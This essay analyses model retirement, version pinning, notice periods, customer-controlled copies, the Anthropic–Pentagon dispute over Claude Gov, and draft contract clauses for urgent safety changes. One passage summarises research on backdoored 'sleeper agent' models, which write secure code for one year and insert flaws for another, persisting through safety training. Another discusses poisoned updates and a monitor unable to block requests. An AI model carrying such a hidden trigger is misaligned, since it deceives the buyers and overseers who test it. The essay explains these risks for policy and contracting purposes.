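On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, giving individual users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

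OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o, as quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). Its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had improved enough to replace GPT-4o, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Neither is a safety reason. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% is still 100,000 people, and if the figure counts free users, it understates how popular the model was among the subscribers who had asked for it back. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two replacements, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

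API customers kept the model for longer, on several different dates.

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, for most users |
| February 16, 2026 | `chatgpt-4o-latest`, a text-only chat version, in OpenAI's API |
| March 31, 2026 | Two 2024 versions on Microsoft's Standard service, which moved customers to GPT-5.1 |
| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in custom GPTs for business and education customers |
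| January 14, 2027 (planned) | The last two dated text versions in OpenAI's API |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that developers had about three months' notice that access would end on February 16. Microsoft also listed one of the two 2024 versions as available until October 1, 2026, probably for customers on a different type of deployment.

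OpenAI publicly gave commercial reasons for retiring GPT-4o, and its conduct fits them, though it may well have been glad to stop offering a model that plaintiffs blamed for deaths. It let businesses keep the model in ChatGPT for seven more weeks and will have sold dated versions through the API for another 11 months, which would be hard to defend if it thought the model was too dangerous to use. The dangers do differ somewhat by use, because a firm that sorts invoices with GPT-4o is in a different position from a lonely person who talks to it every night, but OpenAI did not make that distinction in its announcement.

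OpenAI gave practical reasons for retiring other models in the GPT-4o family. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company said it was shutting down a group of older models in 2026, including preview versions of GPT-4o for audio and search, to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

The August episode still matters for safety because it shows how strong the pressure to restore a model can be. OpenAI agreed to bring back GPT-4o within a day when users objected over convenience and attachment. If it had removed the model for harming people, many of the same users would have protested, and those most dependent on it might have protested loudest. A provider that removes a model for safety needs to say so at once and explain the danger, or the public will see the removal as a product choice and expect the company to reverse it.

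### What a pin protects

Pinning protects customers from updates that make a model worse. The two dated versions of GPT-4o that remained in OpenAI's API in late 2026 came from August and November 2024. A customer who had pinned either one in April 2025 never received the flattering version and needed no rollback, whereas a customer using an alias that followed ChatGPT's model could have received it without changing any code.

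Tests before release sometimes miss serious faults, as OpenAI's did, which is a safety argument for keeping customers on different versions. A bad update then reaches only part of the public at first, so people may notice the fault before it reaches everyone, and they can compare the new version with the old one still in use.

Regulated businesses have another reason to want fixed weights. A hospital, a bank or a maker of medical software often has to test a system before relying on it, keep records showing that it works, and repeat the tests after a significant change. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment (a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements) if its maker substantially modifies it. New weights can change any answer, so a customer cannot easily show that earlier tests still apply.

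Suppose a company's software sorts patients' messages by urgency. The company has tested a pinned version on 4,000 past messages, and two nurses have reviewed every disagreement. Repeating this for a new version takes three weeks. If the provider replaces the weights overnight, the company must either run an untested system or send every message to staff until the tests are finished.

This is a good argument for time to test a replacement, but a weak one for keeping a version that has turned out to be dangerous. The company recorded the model sorting 4,000 messages well, but that was before anyone knew about the fault. Once the provider reports that the version sometimes marks chest pain as routine, the old tests no longer justify using it, and the company's regulator would probably want the company to stop. A careful hospital would send messages to staff for three weeks despite the expense.

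Regulated customers can shorten the gap by planning for it. Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment. A company could therefore specify in that assessment which substitute model it would use after an urgent safety change, which tests it would run first, and which tasks people would take back in the meantime. It would still have to run the tests, but it could design them before an emergency.

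Some customers cannot move to another model even with months to prepare. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app told Google that the app's data had to be processed in Canada. The recommended replacements for Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be available only in the United States, in the European Union or through worldwide routing. If Google had suddenly withdrawn Gemini 2.5 Flash for safety reasons, this customer would have had no acceptable Google model to move to.

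### Counting the exposure

A provider can estimate the harm from leaving an unsafe version in service during a notice period. For example, if a pinned version handles 50,000 requests a day and gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000, it gives 5 dangerous answers a day. Over a 60-day notice period, end users would receive 300.

Under the other published periods, the same fault would produce 225 dangerous answers in 45 days and about 910 in six months. These totals assume constant traffic until the last day, but in practice customers leave gradually and the provider can act in the meantime. The table compares several courses of action over the same 60 days, assuming for simplicity that the replacement does not have the fault.

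| What happens | Dangerous answers in 60 days |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes until the last day | 300 |
| Customers move steadily to the replacement over the 60 days | 150 |
| Customers move a quarter of their traffic at the start of each week | About 53 |
| From the third day, a filter blocks 90% of dangerous answers | 39 |
| The provider withdraws the version after two days | 10 |

The filter does almost as well as withdrawal here, and customers keep the version they tested. But if it also blocks 1% of harmless requests, customers will lose about 500 harmless answers a day, or 29,000 over the remaining 58 days, to prevent 261 dangerous ones. That is about 111 harmless answers lost for each dangerous one prevented, which is reasonable if a dangerous answer means a wrong dose of medicine but too many if it means a rude remark.

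Withdrawal can be far more disruptive. If customers have no substitute ready, it stops all 50,000 answers a day. If they switch to an untested replacement, the result depends on how that model performs. A replacement that gives one dangerous answer in 50,000 requests would still produce 60 in 60 days. The old version would produce 300 in that time, so keeping it in service would add 240. If the replacement had the same fault at the same rate, switching early would not reduce the number of dangerous answers.

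The calculation also depends on what harm a dangerous answer leads to. If one in 100 causes an injury, 300 would lead to about three injuries. If a jailbreak could help someone attack a power grid, counting answers is almost useless, because a single success could outweigh everything else. The case for a full notice period is therefore strongest when the fault is mild, the filter works and many customers would have to move in a hurry, and weakest when the possible harm is severe and no filter can reduce it much.

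### Pins that expire, overlap or allow safety fixes

Providers already use several arrangements that let customers keep a tested version without keeping it forever.

A pin can have an expiry date, as on Microsoft's service, where the customer knows from the start when the version will end. OpenAI offers a looser form to large ChatGPT customers, who can turn on older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. On Bedrock, AWS has retired some older models in stages, keeping them for at least three months as legacy models and then at least three more months for customers still actively using them.

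Expiry dates limit how long faults can accumulate and keep customers in the habit of testing replacements, but they do little about a fault discovered in the third month of an 18-month term. Shorter terms would help, though if they were too short, customers would spend most of their time testing. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, written for software that customers run on isolated machines, require many customers to install each new release within 30 days. That requirement suits ordinary software better than a model, because a new release of a model may change every answer.

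A provider can also run the old version and its replacement in parallel for a time, so that customers can send the same requests to each, compare the answers, and move their traffic in stages. Microsoft aims to make the replacement available about 90 days before retirement on its Global Standard service, but only about 30 days before for customers who reserve capacity in a particular region. It says that choosing a replacement earlier would risk moving customers to a model when better ones were already available.

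The old and new versions may not overlap on the service a customer uses. Before Microsoft moved its Standard customers from two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, GPT-5.1 had not been available on the Standard service. Those customers could test it on another service, but a customer whose data had to stay in one region may not have been able to test it with real data. Microsoft lets customers refuse the automatic move, but their software then stops working when the old version retires.

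Running an unsafe version in parallel with its replacement lets it keep giving dangerous answers until the switch is complete. The customer can reduce the danger by moving the riskiest uses first. The company that sorts patients' messages could send anything mentioning pain or medication to the replacement, or to a nurse, on the first day, and leave appointment requests on the old version while it tests the replacement. Providers are less able to do this because they do not know which of a customer's requests matter most.

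A third arrangement pins the weights but leaves the provider free to make safety fixes around them, such as adding filters. Anthropic's practice is close to this. The customer's tests remain mostly valid because requests that the filters don't block still reach the same model. But the provider could call every filter a safety fix, so the customer needs to know when a filter changes and which requests it affects.

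Some customers might want a version that never receives safety fixes. A researcher who studies how models fail has a fair claim to one, if it is used in a closed setting that doesn't involve the public. A business that serves the public has a much weaker claim, because its end users would bear the risk and probably would not know that the version lacked current safeguards.

The arrangements work best together, in an order based on the exposure figures. The provider can add a filter to the pinned version within days and tell customers what it blocks, then give them time to run a successor with repaired weights alongside the old version and test it. If the filter leaves a serious danger in place, the provider should end the old version early, even if customers haven't finished testing. Over the 60 days in the example, a filter in place by the third day would leave 39 dangerous answers, 10 of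 them from the two days spent building it. Preparing filters in advance therefore reduces exposure more than negotiating a slightly shorter notice period.

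## Copies the provider cannot change, and customers who want them

A provider can always switch off a pinned version on its own servers. Some customers want a copy the provider cannot reach, because they handle secrets, work without an internet connection, or fear the provider will change the model at a bad moment. The provider may keep a contractual right to correct such a copy, but someone else has to make the correction.

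### On a customer's own machines

Some providers license a model to run on the customer's own servers. The provider can still train a repaired version or write a new filter, but the customer has to install it. The customer can also act alone by editing the system prompt, putting its own filter in front of the model or turning off the server, but it usually can't repair a closed model's weights.

A provider can pressure a customer to install a fix by setting a contractual deadline for new releases, as Google does with its 30-day rule for isolated machines, and by ending the licence if the customer refuses. Ending the licence makes further use a breach, but the server keeps running. The provider could gain more control by making the software require a new key every 90 days and refusing to issue one for a dangerous version. Many customers would reject this because it restores the dependence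 on the provider that they were trying to escape.

Regulators can compel the customer directly. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a business to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. The preamble to the EU's new Product Liability Directive also says that a maker that supplied a safety update should not be liable for its absence if the owner failed to install it. So a clinic that leaves a repair uninstalled for three months may itself be liable for the resulting injuries.

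### On an isolated government network

Governments keep much of their classified work on networks with no connection to the public internet. Someone has to transfer a new model onto these networks by an approved route, and the government tests it before use. The provider often can't see the requests or answers, so it learns of a fault only if the government reports it or the same fault appears in a civilian version.

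A government that runs its own copy of a model decides whether to install the provider's repair, and hardly anyone outside the government can force it to. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A minister or legislature can order a department to install the repair, but the provider can only warn the department, refuse to supply later versions or sue over the contract.

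### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the copies people download. It can publish a repaired version, but each user chooses whether to switch. Users with enough skill can repair their own copies or train the safeguards away. A cloud company that runs the model for customers can add filters or withdraw its service, but this does not affect copies elsewhere.

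A developer may also be unable to use the licence to stop people from running a model they have downloaded. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission irrevocably. A government can order a developer to stop distributing a model and businesses in its territory to stop using it, but it cannot find every private copy or reach those abroad. Testing before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer has no dependable way to correct a mistake afterwards.

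Customers who use open weights get the most stable model available, since no provider can retire it, but they take on work that a provider would otherwise do. A bank that builds on open weights has to follow reports of new jailbreaks and write its own filters, or pay another company to do so.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over what the military could use Claude for. The department later came to see a provider's control over a model as a danger in itself.

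US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military some uses it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

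In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep those two assurances. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

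On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from sensitive systems, or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

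The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The Pentagon gave its own units up to 180 days to remove Claude.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified the designation by writing in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this episode to the software company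 Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Michael made a more practical complaint in a later declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under fire can hardly wait for a supplier's answer. But the call would have settled only whether the contract allowed the use. Anthropic had no way to stop the software while the two sides talked.

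In sworn evidence that the government did not rebut, two Anthropic executives said the company could not access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before the Pentagon approved it. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

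The government's argument then changed. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off the Pentagon's Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned".

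A poisoned update is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer's tests could easily miss such a trigger.

However, the government gave the California court no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A supplier that had agreed to every Pentagon demand could also poison an update. The government said its worry would remain regardless of its contractual rights, so by the government's own account, signing would not have removed the danger. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular was not trustworthy.

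### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes that, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, give him separate powers. The company therefore challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It won the first case and lost the second.

| | California court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25, 2026 |
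|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, first enacted for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Could the Pentagon have done less? | It could have used ordinary purchasing powers, and never explained why these were inadequate | It could make a clean break without examining every use of Claude |
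| Advance warning | The Constitution required it | Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards, which was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the official reasons for the designation looked like a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a risk. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin set the designation aside but rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

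The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war.

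At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch. He was more interested in the model's unpredictability, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

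Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude with noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had also presented evidence that it could not access a deployed model. The majority responded that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one.

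The majority's best point is that a customer that controls its own copy is safe from a sudden change but still depends on the supplier for the next model. If the next Claude refused more military tasks, the Pentagon could decline to install it, but would then have to keep using an ageing model. But a customer can end this dependence by buying from another supplier, as Hegseth himself said the Pentagon could. It does not need to label the first supplier a security risk.

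The majority's reading could also cover ordinary safety work. A provider that trains a new version to refuse help with bioweapons is changing what the product does, and the change would fall within the definition even if the provider had good reasons for it. A provider that hosts a model and can suspend it within hours has far more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The ruling doesn't make such corrections unlawful or give private customers new rights, but it gives a company that wants military contracts a reason to surrender its control or accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes.

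Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Based on the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

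Her reading fits the list better, because "manipulate" in the majority's sense would cover almost any software update and make the other verbs nearly redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 law, where the older one refers to an adversary. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that older, narrower definition, so the two rulings are compatible.

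On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The second designation remains in force until the court acts.

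### The case for a copy nobody can change remotely

The Pentagon's accusation against Anthropic was weak, but its general worry is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

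Suppose analysts have spent months learning how a model expresses doubt in its summaries of intercepted messages. If the provider replaced the weights overnight, the analysts might mistake a guess for a firm conclusion. A suspension would leave them with no summaries. Either could happen without bad faith by the provider, and a government can also cause one, as when a government order took Fable 5 offline in June. A hospital performing an operation or a crew landing an aircraft would have similar reasons to refuse remote changes.

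The same isolation also preserves faults. If the model sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates, it will keep doing so until someone installs a fix. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, so it could not count the errors or tell whether they were getting worse. The soldiers and civilians at risk would have no say in when the fix was installed, and probably would not know that a fix existed.

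### Letting the customer decide when to install a fix

As a compromise, the provider can prepare the repair and let the customer choose when it takes effect. The Pentagon already had roughly this arrangement for Claude Gov, because it controlled when each new model went into use. Nobody could change the model during an operation, but it could still be updated at other times.

The arrangement works much better if the provider reports a fault immediately instead of waiting until it has a repair. Suppose the translation model handles 2,000 messages a day and drops a "not" in one of every 5,000, or 0.4 errors a day. The provider delivers a new version on day 3, and the customer needs ten days to test it. If the customer installs it on day 13, the old version will have made about 5 such errors. If a commander postpones installation until an operation ends on day 40, the old version will have made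 16. But if the provider warns the customer on day 1, human translators can check the most important messages, and the commander can wait with much less risk.

The provider also needs information from the customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners on a solution. On an isolated network, the provider sees nothing, so it would depend entirely on the customer to report such a fault and supply examples for training.

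Replacing a whole model can combine a safety repair with changes the customer does not want. A new version might fix a translation fault but also refuse more surveillance work, giving the customer a reason not to install it. Providers can reduce this problem by delivering urgent fixes as separate filters or system-prompt edits where possible. When a fix requires new weights, they can list every intended change in behaviour so that the customer can test for each. The customer needs to keep the old version ready for a rollback, because the repair may introduce a new fault.

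The greatest weakness of the middle course, in which the customer decides when to install a repair, is that the customer may never install it. Someone running an operation can usually find a reason to wait, so the decision is safer with an official who is not responsible for the operation and has to record the reason for each delay. If the customer is a business that serves the public, the provider can reasonably insist on a deadline, with a shorter one for more serious faults. A provider has little means of enforcing a deadline on a military, and if it stops supplying repairs in protest, the faulty model stays in use.

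Giving the Pentagon a copy of the model that it controlled would not have settled its dispute with Anthropic. This would have removed the fear of a remote shutdown, and careful testing would have reduced but not eliminated the fear of a poisoned update. The two sides would still have disagreed about autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon could have used its copy for either without Anthropic finding out.

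## Writing a safety-change clause

Customers can't refuse a change to a model that runs on the provider's machines, but they can try to negotiate a clause that sets out when the provider may act urgently and what it will then owe them. A provider that has promised notice of changes also needs this clause, so that it can act quickly against a danger without breaking its promise.

### Published clauses to start from

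Public buyers have published most of the available template contract clauses. The most detailed clause on changes to an AI model is a draft that the US General Services Administration (GSA) released for comment in June 2026, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA said it would gather feedback before deciding what to do next.

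The draft treats planned and urgent changes differently. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), a contractor would have to give 30 days' notice before making a planned material change or replacing or discontinuing a model. When replacing a model, it would also have to let the government try the successor alongside the old one. For an emergency change, it would only have to give immediate notice. It would also have seven days to report any change it found had weakened safeguards or made answers worse.

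An earlier draft, from March, required a contractor to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days after a major revision, or 15 after a minor one, before removing the old one, according to Winvale, a consultancy for government contractors. Without an urgent track, that rule would keep a dangerous model running for a month after a major revision.

Lawyers read parts of the June draft differently. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) describe the emergency deadline as "as soon as practicable" rather than immediate. They also report that GSA dropped a March rule that barred models from refusing requests because of a provider's own policies, but Letson and colleagues list that rule among the provisions that stayed. A provider would want to settle whether the rule still applies before signing,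 because it could forbid the stricter filter that a safety-change clause is meant to allow.

Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the European Union's model clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, as non-binding. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* lists "immediate" corrective action among their requirements. The clauses therefore require the supplier to act, whereas a safety exception only permits it to. A customer that might be sued over a dangerous answer has good reason to want that duty in the contract, but a provider will resist it because every day spent investigating could be a breach.

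Australia's government published its own model clauses in the same month, and Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* recommends them to private companies as a guide. For private contracts in Britain, the Society for Computers and Law has produced a set that includes a part on termination and suspension events (*EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, 2024).

### Choosing the trigger

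The trigger determines when the provider may skip the ordinary notice period. A list of faults, such as help with weapons or hacking, is the easiest kind of trigger for a customer to check, but it omits faults the drafters didn't foresee, such as flattery, which few drafters would have listed in 2024.

The clause could also use a severity level from Anthropic's scale. That scale covers only jailbreaks, and the provider does the scoring, so it cannot be the only trigger. The clause could let the provider act at once on any jailbreak at level 3 or above and require it to justify its action in other cases.

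The most flexible trigger is the provider's reasonable belief that a danger exists. It covers unforeseen faults and lets the provider act on incomplete evidence, which is usually all it has when a problem first appears. The word "reasonable" protects the customer because an arbitrator can ask whether the evidence would have persuaded a sensible provider. If the clause instead lets the provider act "in its sole discretion", the arbitrator has little to review. The clause should also require the provider to record its evidence at the time, so that it can't assemble its reasons after a complaint.

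A clause that lets the provider act on a reasonable belief must also state what that belief has to be about. It is better to list serious outcomes, such as injury or serious crime, than the faults that might cause them.

A badly written trigger can let a provider withdraw a model for commercial reasons. Suppose a clause lets the provider act "to protect the service, its users or its business". An old model has become expensive to run, so the provider withdraws it without the six months' notice it promised customers, and says, truthfully, that its newer model is safer. The newer model costs 40% more, so one customer's monthly bill rises from $100,000 to $140,000. Anthropic's suspension clause has a similar weakness, since a material increase in cost is one of its grounds.

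The clause can exclude a change that the provider would have made at the same time and to the same extent even without the danger. Excluding every change with a commercial benefit would be too broad, because providers often have both safety and commercial reasons for a change.

Government orders need a separate trigger, since a provider may have to obey an order even if it believes the danger is trivial. This trigger should cover only binding orders. If an official requests a change or suspension without ordering it, the provider can act under the first trigger, but only if the provider itself reasonably believes there is a danger.

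### How far the provider may go

Customers want the provider to use the mildest measure that works, but early in an incident the provider often does not know which measure that is. If the contract requires "the least restrictive measure", customers can argue after every suspension that a filter would have been enough, and the provider's lawyers may delay a suspension while they consider that argument. A fixed sequence that allows suspension only after a filter fails is worse, because attackers keep their access while the provider tries the filter.

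A fairer clause requires the measure to be reasonably necessary on the facts the provider has at the time. A second duty, to narrow the measure as the provider learns more, gives the customer more protection. On Friday night, for example, a provider might block all code-writing, then by Tuesday limit the block to one kind of attack code.

### Notice before, or an explanation after

Two commercial templates include notice periods that can delay an urgent repair. Aona's *AI Vendor Contract Clauses* suggests 60 days' notice of material changes to a model version or system prompt that affect, among other things, accuracy or safety filters. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* offers buyers a clause requiring 60 days' notice before the supplier deploys any new AI system that will process customer data. A safety classifier is an AI system that processes customer data, so the second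 clause could delay a new filter, though this was probably not intended.

Without a safety exception, either clause could delay an urgent filter for two months, as in the heart-medicine example. ThoughtRiver reports that suppliers resist long notice periods because they slow innovation. Safety is a stronger objection, and a buyer can accept a safety exception without giving up notice of ordinary changes.

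After an urgent change, customers need two messages. The first should arrive within a day and list what has stopped working and what to use instead. The second can follow some days later and explain the danger and the likely effect on harmless uses. GSA's draft would require every notice to include the provider's evaluation approach and any rollback available. That information is useful, but the provider may not have done an evaluation when it sends the first message. The provider also needs permission to leave out details that would help an attacker.

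The clause should set the deadline for the first message as a fixed number of hours. If it says "as soon as practicable", a provider could wait a week and argue that it had complied. "Immediately" would put the provider in breach if everyone spent the first hour on the repair. The clause should also state that a late message does not make the safety measure itself a breach. Otherwise, the provider might delay the repair until its lawyers had approved the message.

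Customers also need to hear about a danger the provider has confirmed but not yet fixed, because they may be able to protect their own end users. The National Law Review recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose safety incidents as well as model updates.

### A substitute that somebody has tested

When a provider withdraws a model, the customer first needs a replacement. Terms.Law recommends giving the vendor a right, and in serious deals a duty, to supply a comparable model, with a quality floor so that it cannot replace a leading model with one two generations older. OpenAI already accepts a similar duty for intellectual property infringement. If its service seems likely to infringe, OpenAI must either obtain the right to continue it or provide a modified or replacement service, and it may end the contract only if neither option is commercially practicable.

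The provider has fair reasons to limit this duty. Its other models may have the same fault, or may lack the capacity to take on every customer at once. The provider also cannot promise that a different model will behave identically in a product the provider has never seen.

"Comparable" means little unless someone has tested the substitute on the customer's work. Suppose an insurer sorts 5,000 claims a week with a model that is right 97% of the time, and its contract promises a substitute that scores at least 95% as well. That sounds strict, but it allows a score of about 92.2%:

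0.95 × 97% = 92.15%

Errors would rise from 150 a week to about 393, more than two and a half times as many. A floor that limits errors to, say, one and a half times the original number protects the insurer much better. The substitute might also write dates in a different format, and the insurer's software might then reject every answer.

The remedy is to name the substitute model when signing the contract and let the customer test it regularly. GSA's period of parallel access to the old and new models works for planned replacements, but in an emergency the old model may be too dangerous to keep running for comparison.

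### Review, restoration and exit

A rule that makes the provider review a temporary measure every week and report whether it is still needed is better than a fixed deadline for restoring the model. A deadline, such as 14 days, would push the provider to bring the model back before it was safe. But if the clause has neither a deadline nor a review, a temporary limit can last for months.

Ordinary dispute procedures are too slow to help. OpenAI's standard terms allow 60 days for informal talks before either side can start arbitration, and Anthropic's allow 45. A dispute about a 19-day suspension would still be in informal talks weeks after the model came back. The clause should therefore let the customer speak promptly with someone authorized to narrow the change or suspension.

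The customer needs to be able to leave if the suspension continues. Terms.Law recommends a right to do so after a stated number of days without service, "whatever the cause", with a refund of unused prepayments. It uses the 19-day June suspension as a guide to choosing the number, and suggests that customers consider in advance whether they would want to leave after 10 days or after 30. The provider can reasonably ask for a period long enough to repair the model.

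Leaving also takes preparation. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* advises customers to plan what they would need to change providers in 90 to 180 days, including their prompts, test results and logs. It also recommends run-off support, in which the old service continues while the customer moves. Run-off support works when a contract expires, but a provider cannot safely offer it for a model it withdrew as dangerous. Suppose a customer can end the contract on day 10 but needs 90 days to move. It can stop paying for the missing service, but it will have no product for another 80 days unless it has a substitute ready.

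### A short model clause

The clause below combines these choices. The figures in square brackets are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to fit the wording to the rest of the contract and the governing law.

> 1. The Provider may change, restrict, suspend or withdraw a model without the notice this contract otherwise requires if (a) it reasonably believes, on evidence it records at the time, that the model's behaviour or misuse creates a material risk of death, injury, serious psychological harm, serious crime, or major damage to property, data or essential services; or (b) a binding legal order, or a condition for lifting one, requires it to act.
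> 2. The Provider may not rely on 1(a) for a measure it would have taken at the same time and to the same extent without the risk.
> 3. The measure must go no further, and last no longer, than is reasonably necessary on the facts the Provider has.
> 4. The Provider must email the Customer's named contacts before acting if it safely can, and otherwise within [24 hours] of acting, stating what is affected and what the Customer can use instead. Within [five business days] it must explain the risk and the likely effect on harmless uses. It must also promptly report any confirmed but uncorrected risk described in 1(a). It may omit details that would help an attacker or that the law forbids it to disclose.
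> 5. The order form names a substitute model and a set of test cases, which the Customer may run without charge [twice a year]. The substitute qualifies if it makes no more than [1.5 times] as many errors as the original. If the Provider removes a model or function, it must offer the substitute at no higher price, unless the substitute shares the risk or the law forbids it.
> 6. Every [seven days] the Provider must review the measure, report the result, and narrow or lift the measure if it can. On request, a manager with authority to change the measure must speak to the Customer within [two business days].
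> 7. The Customer owes no fees or minimum payments for use that the measure prevents. If the measure materially reduces the Customer's use for [ten days] and no qualifying substitute is available, the Customer may end the contract. The Provider must then refund unused prepayments and cancel any remaining minimum payments. This paragraph does not apply to a risk that the Customer's own breach caused.
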